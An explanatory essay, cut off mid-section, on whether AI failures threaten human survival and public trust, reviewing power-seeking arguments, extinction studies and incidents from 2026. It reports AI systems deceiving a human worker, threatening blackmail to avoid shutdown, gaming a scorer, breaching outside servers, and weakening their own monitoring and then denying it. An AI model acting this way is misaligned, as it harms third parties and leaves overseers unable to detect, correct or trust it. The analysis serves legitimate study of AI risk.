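# AI failures as a threat to human survival and public trust: the arguments and the evidence

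## The claim and its separate parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers did not want. Many of the recorded harms have affected particular people and firms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, lists wrong medical diagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. Some researchers and heads of AI companies go much further and claim that failures of AI safety could threaten whole societies.

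The larger claim has two versions. In the survival version, AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the trust version, AI failures erode people's confidence in courts, banks, governments and the press until those institutions stop working. People often conflate the two, and each combines several smaller claims. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of possible routes to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step of a route does not automatically support the other steps. For example, an experiment in which a model misbehaves is evidence that models misbehave, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could stop them or what voters would think of their government afterwards.

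### Where the two claims come from

The worry that machines could threaten human survival is older than the computer. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk, quoted in Information Age, that we should at some stage expect "the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described one way a machine could cause disaster. If it plans a war by playing it as a game, and the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, it may win on points at the cost of national survival. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" a few years later. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, gave the subject its name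 and warned that the makers of a superintelligent system might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind.

The trust claim is newer than the survival claim and has different origins. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a 2020 Alan Turing Institute report, built on the idea of epistemic security, meaning a society's ability to protect how it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. In a pandemic, for example, a democracy needs people to act together, which they cannot do without a reliable account of what is happening. AI was and still is one threat among several in this line of work. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) lists it alongside the decline of local news, foreign information campaigns and dependence on a few online platforms.

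The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, called for work on the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TechTarget reported the objection that society should first deal with the bias that AI systems already show. The statement does not mention trust or explain how extinction would come about, so it is good evidence of what the signatories feared but not of how it would happen.

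More recent official statements of the trust claim are surprisingly mild. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) connects the growing number of real-world incidents with the need for a "trusted AI ecosystem" that would avoid a backlash. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can erode trust and impede adoption. Both fear that people will turn away from AI, which is far less severe than institutions collapsing. Someone who thinks current AI is dangerous might welcome it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) goes much further. It says the most consequential failure may be the erosion of the means by which people and institutions "detect, contest, and correct error".

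### Four links

Taken apart, the claim that AI failures threaten society contains at least these four:

1. An AI failure, or many of them, leads directly to an existential catastrophe.
2. AI failures lower people's trust.
3. Lower trust breaks institutions.
4. Broken institutions make an existential catastrophe more likely.

The direct link to catastrophe does not depend on the other three. A system that escaped its operators' control could do the same damage whether or not people had trusted it. The link covers both a single abrupt event and what Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative pathway, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes collapse. Even this direct link has several stages, and the step from each to the next needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical route into a hazard, real effects in the world, spread on a large scale, a failure to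 intervene, a catastrophe for civilization, and a failure to recover.

The argument that AI failures threaten human survival by lowering public trust has several steps, and their probabilities multiply. To use invented numbers, if there is a one-in-two chance that AI failures badly lower trust, a one-in-ten chance that institutions then break, and a rise of one percentage point in the chance of existential catastrophe if they do, the total added risk is a twentieth of a percentage point. So a person can find every step fairly plausible and still end up with a small total. Institutional breakdown would still matter, since a country whose courts have stopped working is in serious trouble even if humanity's survival was never in question. If breakdown does raise the chance of existential catastrophe, it is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that makes a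 catastrophe from other causes more likely.

The links can also hold when no AI system has failed. Seger recounts that in 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp damaged trust in the British lender Metro Bank and led customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes a route that the list does not capture well. It argues that institutions such as hospitals and airlines stay safe because staff and customers can report mistakes, dispute them and learn from them, and that AI could weaken those channels. If it did, even modest error rates could make these institutions fragile over time. They could decay in this way while the public still trusted them.

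### What counts as an AI failure

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system or its safeguards do not work as the makers or users intended, causing or nearly causing harm. The most familiar kind is a malfunction, where the system gets its task wrong. In one case that Bengio and colleagues collect, a system cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such policy existed.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin that sat in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still made its way skillfully to the old spot. Going to that spot and getting the coin had earned identical rewards, so the training did not favor one goal over the other. In a more public case, an early version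 of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended that either, though Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

Safeguards against misuse can fail while the model does what its user wants. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes still get the harmful answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps.

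Harm can also come from the way many systems interact. In one documented case, several agents mismanaged a shared resource because each agent's incentives conflicted with the group's welfare. Errors can pass from agent to agent, and agents built on the same underlying model may all fail at once. It can be hard to identify a single system that failed. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found little proof of such failures in systems in ordinary use.

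Some of the most discussed damage to trust can occur without an AI failure. Seger describes fabricated videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance journalist, which led one person to put £76,000 into an investment fund that did not exist. The software that made the video presumably worked very well. A safeguard failed if the software's maker had banned such videos and the fraudster got round the ban; otherwise nothing failed, because the tool did what its user intended. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about misuse in general. Evidence about deepfakes is therefore relevant to whether AI damages trust, which is a broader question than whether AI *failures* do.

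### Existential catastrophe, and disasters that societies survive

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes both definitions, along with Ord's explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of other animals or of whatever might succeed our species. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refers more broadly to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might die out too early, or might survive but permanently lose most of what it could have become. Bostrom chose this wording because he thinks membership of a biological species is not what we have reason to value. On his view, if our descendants altered themselves until they were no longer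 *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe in any sense. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, define human extinction strictly, as the disappearance of every living member of the species.

So the definitions can classify the same future differently. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One open question is whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future turns out or by the prospects people had at the time.

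*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts extinction as one form of existential catastrophe, alongside a collapse of civilization from which there is no recovery and a dystopia from which there is no way out. For AI, the dystopia deserves particular attention because it can begin without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent disempowerment in which people hand over more and more decisions and lose any realistic means of taking them back, perhaps while living in material comfort.

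All the definitions require permanence, which is a very demanding condition. Bostrom grades risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and by severity, and separates "endurable" harm from "crushing" harm. He observes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. They were among the worst events in history, but they were not existential catastrophes. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw a bigger one between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

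One can reject that ranking and still accept what it implies about evidence. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild civilization even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not happen. A financial crash or a regional war set off by AI would be grave, but showing that it could happen would not provide that explanation.

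### Trust in what, and whether anything has earned it

"Trust", like "catastrophe", is ambiguous, partly because people can trust or distrust different things, including AI systems, AI companies, the institutions that use AI, recorded evidence and other people. The passenger who heard about a non-existent fare might stop trusting the chatbot, the company that built the model behind it, or the airline that used it. In one of the crises Seger imagines, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence break the legal system. In another, deepfakes falsely blame a minority community for a chemical attack and set off retaliation against it. A fall in trust in one of these five does not establish a fall in trust in the others.

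In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that the sensible reply to a vague question such as whether you trust primary school teachers is "To do what?" She trusts one teacher she knows to teach a class to read but would not let her drive the school minibus. Opinion polls don't capture this kind of judgement. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, 90% of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but these figures don't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor.

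In her larger argument, she separates trust, a willingness to rely on someone or something, from trustworthiness, which is whether that reliance is deserved. She calls more trust "a stupid aim". The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Investors wrongly trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their money, and parents who wrongly distrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles.

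If O'Neill is right, a drop in trust after an AI failure is not in itself a harm. Users who stop relying on a chatbot that threatens people have learned something true about it. The harm comes when people distrust something that deserved their reliance. O'Neill thinks public debate encourages this when commentators take a scandal such as the auditing of Enron and suggest that the whole profession is the same.

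Her view has a weak spot, though. Metro Bank was solvent, and its customers' mistaken attitudes cost it deposits anyway. Being trustworthy did not protect it. O'Neill's answer is that institutions must also give people usable evidence that they are trustworthy, and she admits that this often goes badly. In the lecture on auditors she remarks that decades of stricter accountability have coincided with falling trust in the polls. (In the other talk she finds little sign in the polls that trust has fallen at all, so the trend is not something to lean on.)

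The opposite mistake is to trust AI too much. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked, and a patient who believes such an answer is worse off than one who doubts it. They also describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate, so a poll of those evaluators might well have shown rising trust.

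## How one failure could lead to sudden, permanent catastrophe

In the two usual accounts of how an AI failure could lead directly to an existential catastrophe, people either weaponize very powerful AI or lose control of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), written after researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned of the danger, describes both. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, had already named malicious use and an irreversible loss of control among the extreme risks. The loss-of-control account needs a longer argument, because its proponents have to explain why a machine would become dangerous when nobody wanted it to.

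### Why a system might resist its makers

The argument starts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with a Kantian tradition in which a more rational being also understands better what is moral and is better able to act on it. If that tradition were right about machines, a sufficiently intelligent system would work out for itself that it should not harm us. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offers a counterexample. If engineers program a system to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it will not conclude that it ought to win. But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect bad goals. Carlsmith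 points out that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means help achieve very different goals. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost anything. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells Bostrom's well-known example of a superintelligent system told to make paper clips. The system takes resources from every other activity and, because people would want to stop it, starts to protect itself against them.

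*Why They Disagree* (2025) records the computer scientist Yann LeCun's objection that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species, and that engineers have little incentive to build it into machines. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious, but it doesn't answer the paper-clip argument, which requires only a plan in which power is useful. Carlsmith thinks the possibility of seeking power separates AI from other dangerous technology, since nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

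A modern AI system's goals could be wrong because developers do not write them in directly. They adjust the system until it behaves well by some measure, and more than one goal can produce the same good behavior, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's old position. Sometimes the measure itself is wrong. Brookings describes an agent that developers wanted to win a racing game but trained to collect points. It went round in circles collecting points.

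A faulty system does little damage if nobody uses it, so the argument also needs a reason why someone would. Carlsmith mostly points to competition. A system may be very profitable and pass its tests, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. If the safer method is slower or gives a weaker product, a cautious developer falls behind a careless one. There may also be many developers, and a disaster could happen even if only the least cautious one deploys a faulty system.

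The last step makes the failure permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the view that switching on a superintelligent system before solving alignment would be irreversible, because the system would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals. A system that had made enough copies of itself might be impossible to remove without, say, shutting down the internet. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling such a system forever to building a "perpetual safety machine".

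I think this last step of the argument needs the most support. Carlsmith is worried about the outcome, but he says that getting power is much harder than seeking it. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, some kinds of science need laboratories and staff, and large projects are difficult to hide. A rogue system would also face defenders with their own AI, and perhaps other rogue systems with different goals.

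### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

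| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
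| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not give a new figure for each premise.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises only 40% each. Doubling both to 80% raises the total to about 21%, and halving both to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises can set them to 100%, which gives just under 10%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. I would not rely on the 5% figure for anything, but the list of premises is useful because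 it lets two people find out which one they disagree about.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps, as Carlsmith does with six, can bias an estimate downwards. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so every added step lowers the total. They may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had already happened. If misaligned systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, the usual defenses would already have failed at least once. To check for this bias, Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he already had the first answer in mind. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive. He therefore treats his figure as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe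 and would add a percentage point or two.

He also has doubts about the story. The whole of it struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such specific visions usually turn out wrong. He also discussed it mostly with people who already worried about it.

The fourth and fifth premises of Carlsmith's calculation add up the effects of many systems and do not require a single machine or a sudden event. Carlsmith says he gives less weight than some other writers to a very rapid rise in capabilities or to one system dominating the world. His 5% therefore includes slow disempowerment involving many systems as well as abrupt disempowerment, so the probability of a catastrophe from one sudden failure must be lower than 5%.

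### The case for near-certainty

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent system with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the system will want once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its preferences to differ from what the developers trained for, and their main comparison is human evolution. As a reader commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten, evolution shaped people to have as many surviving children as possible, but people who know this do not organize their lives around it. In the same way, a superintelligent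 system would know what its makers wanted but would be unlikely to care.

The argument does not assume that the system is malicious. A system with strange preferences could use the energy and materials that people need to live, and people might get in its way or build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from failures but could not do so here. They can practice only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the first real test of their methods on a stronger system comes when failure is already fatal.

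To compare this with Carlsmith's estimate, we can set aside whether the systems get built. If his first two premises are true, his other four give about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who put 99% on each of those four would get 96%. Some of this gap arises because Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about systems that far exceed humans at nearly everything, while Carlsmith's need only beat the best humans at some important tasks. He warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable".

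I find the point about practice stronger than the one about evolution. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately inspect a system, retrain it and test it again. Carlsmith calls the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering", but he counts human control over the process as an important difference. Even if a system's preferences are not exactly what we wanted, it does not follow that nothing in them will make it spare us. Carlsmith allows that developers might remove the tendency to harm people directly even from a system that still seeks power in other ways. As for practice, LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems, and if he is right, each generation provides some practice for the next. But a system might still behave differently once it had a real chance of winning.

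### When a person wants the harm

The argument that misuse could cause a catastrophe relies on much less theory. A person or group wants to cause mass harm, an AI system can help, and safeguards fail to stop it from doing so. The system need not have any goals of its own. A model that did exactly what every user asked would be more dangerous here than one that did not, so solving the alignment problem in that narrow sense would not prevent this kind of catastrophe.

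Several things must then happen for the attempt to become a catastrophe. The help must add substantially to what the person could have done without it. The person must obtain materials and equipment and use them successfully, which a chatbot cannot do for them. The authorities must fail to notice in time, and the harm must spread faster than the response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* examines AI together with biology, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and military decisions, and argues that the danger comes more from their interactions than from any one of them. For instance, a cyberattack would be worse if it disabled the services that respond to an outbreak.

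Misuse is a more believable route to a very large disaster than loss of control, because people who want to kill many others already exist. It is a weaker route to an existential catastrophe, because most attackers want to win a war, punish an enemy or make money, and human extinction would defeat those aims. Someone who did want to kill everybody would still have to reach people on remote islands, and would have no second chance if some survived.

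### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined that physical problem in detail. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

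They worked through three means of extinction:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that designed pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone they infected. The obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them.
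- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Someone would have to produce them secretly on an industrial scale.

RAND's findings on whether AI could cause human extinction are tentative. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, which says the team could not determine whether a pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The report calls geoengineering "a true extinction threat" but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. It also suggests that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centers, and that a small remnant of humanity might die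 in a later natural disaster.

In all three cases the team concluded that an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last requirement is very hard to meet at present, because power stations and data centers need staff, and an AI that killed the staff early would shut itself down before it finished. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that someone could create a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident.

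Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the RAND team pictured an AI acting faster than it would need to. It argues that once people have lost control they will probably not get it back, so the AI could take as long as it liked, and that the AI could make some people kill others, as has happened in past genocides. This is a fair criticism of the individual scenarios, but it assumes that an AI could take control of the world in the first place, which is the step that most needs proof.

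The study's claim that an AI would need extinction as its objective is more open to dispute than its physics. The team argued that geoengineering on that scale could not happen unintentionally because it would require hiding the work. But the usual fear about misaligned AI is that it would kill people while pursuing something else. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions systems that end humanity because they do not really care about it, and Carlsmith lists indifference to food, water, air and a habitable climate among the possible mechanisms. A system already running much of the world's industry could do this kind of damage without planning to kill anyone.

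The RAND study also does not address permanent disempowerment, which is an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if everyone survives. An AI that still needed human maintainers would have a reason to keep people alive and under its control. RAND's results suggest that human extinction would be hard to cause, but they provide little evidence about Carlsmith's fifth premise.

### Whether trained models have the right kind of goals

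The loss-of-control argument depends on systems that pursue goals, and Brookings denies that AI models have any of their own. It sees them as tools that do what people tell them to do and only appear to have a purpose. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because some models in Brookings's own examples deceived or threatened people, and whether the models wanted anything in a deeper sense makes no difference to those people. When researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, the model told the worker that it had impaired vision. In another test, an Anthropic model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its tasks.

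Lying to complete one task is far from what the argument requires. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals from the claims that such systems will seek power and that this will permanently disempower humanity. The CAPTCHA case supports only the idea that a model can choose a means its makers dislike. A system that behaved well for months in order to seize power later would need a goal that lasted from one task to the next and concerned what happened after the current one ended. Carlsmith thought that even the useful systems of the future might lack such a goal. He gave the second premise 80% rather than a higher probability partly because collections of specialized programs might do the work without any of them planning on a large scale.

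Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and they rarely discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on. This is a serious criticism of those papers, but the review left out the books and reports in which much of the debate takes place. Carlsmith's version of the argument assumes an AI that can plan and has an accurate picture of how power works, but it doesn't assume that the AI is conscious.

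### Whether capability brings power

The best-known alternative to these arguments accepts that AI may become extremely capable. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. In its account, loss of control happens in two stages. Growing capability first gives a system power, and the system then uses that power against people. Alignment research tries to prevent the second stage, while Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first by limiting how much power even a very capable system can gain.

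Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their safety methods from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it as it works, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor stronger ones. None of these methods requires knowing the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will have the special advantages assumed in takeover stories. They make the testable prediction that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

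Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that safety concerns slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work, often by decades. The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. Shortly before the reply was written, Grok's developer released an update after which the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The reply also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

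Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with different figures on doctors. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

The argument about doctors is mostly irrelevant to human survival. The AI Futures Project names three groups whose use of AI matters most in its scenario: the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use its best model to help develop the next one without a hospital's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Their case is therefore least developed for the settings where a single failure could do the most harm.

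Controls also work only if people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to ensure this for the most part, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect regulation to handle the rest. They point out that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all raced to cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. But the rest of society survived the accidents in those industries and learned from them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a superintelligent system would allow any accidents of that kind.

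Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) suggests that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. This matters for the engineering approach too, because an operator who limits a system's access has to guess what it could still do with what remains, and guessing gets harder as the system gets more capable.

### Objections that 2026 has weakened

Some objections to the catastrophe argument were doubts about how good AI would become. The clearest example is the Brookings essay, published in July 2025, which argued that the gains from training ever larger models had stalled and that AI companies were not close to building systems that could threaten us. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician.

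That last claim is out of date. In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same progress weakens the essay's doubts about long-term planning. The essay also observed that recent progress was concentrated in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers can be checked against known solutions during training. That observation has held up better, since AI's most striking successes of 2026, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, are mostly in these fields. Success there doesn't show that a system could run a secret chemical industry or outwit a government.

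The Brookings essay accepted that alignment was a major unsolved problem and that building generally intelligent systems before making progress on it would be extremely risky. It did not treat the risk as urgent because it argued that there was "plenty of time". Its argument about capabilities no longer holds, so a reader who still accepts its view of alignment ends up much closer to Carlsmith's position.

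Recent progress weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less. They wrote in 2025 that their thesis did not depend on progress stalling and that a new breakthrough should not count against it, because the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI system. A better model still can't grant itself access to a bank or speed up a clinical trial. They also said that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating loop, and conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. AI that does part of the research under human direction is not recursive self-improvement, but it is closer to it than AI was when they wrote. RAND's physical constraints have changed least, because the number of warheads and the spread of the human population do not depend on how good the models are.

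Bengio and colleagues write in the latest International AI Safety Report that, to escape control permanently, an AI system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. They judge that current systems show early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. They also report that experts disagree widely about how likely it is to happen later. Their evidence ends in December 2025, so it does not cover the AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026.

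## What the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 show

During 2026, AI agents in security tests attacked the computer systems of organizations outside the tests. People often call these events loss-of-control incidents. Strictly speaking, operators lose control only when they cannot stop or correct a system, and in the best-documented cases they did stop it once they understood what was happening. The incidents are therefore mainly evidence about whether AI systems do harmful things that nobody asked for and whether anyone notices in time, which are earlier steps of the argument.

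### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it ran them without the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

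Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on such tasks began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical account, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

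When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach on July 21, it said that the agents had been looking for the test's answers. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags needed to pass. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags, and they searched Hugging Face's files for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, without attacking anyone.

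METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models. OpenAI said in a July 28 update that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

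OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. On May 12 an agent left the first note asking other agents for help, and later that month an internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert led security staff to the board again, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the shared service on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its agents until July 20, nine days after the break-in and ten weeks after the first note. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

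The attack had mostly died down by itself. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own network until an alert on July 19 led the company to stop the tests. By July 25, OpenAI had halted all work with the research model.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

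In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, about three months later. The case matters as evidence mainly because of this delay. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had said in its July 28 update that it had so far found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That may still be true, but OpenAI had not finished its search at the time.

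Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported two more recent cases on October 20. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The effects were small, but the two cases deserve attention because an agent that weakens its own monitoring, for whatever reason, makes its next failure harder to catch.

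### The UK institute's test and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July, about two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and deliberately left the internet connection open, so the agents did not have to escape to get online.

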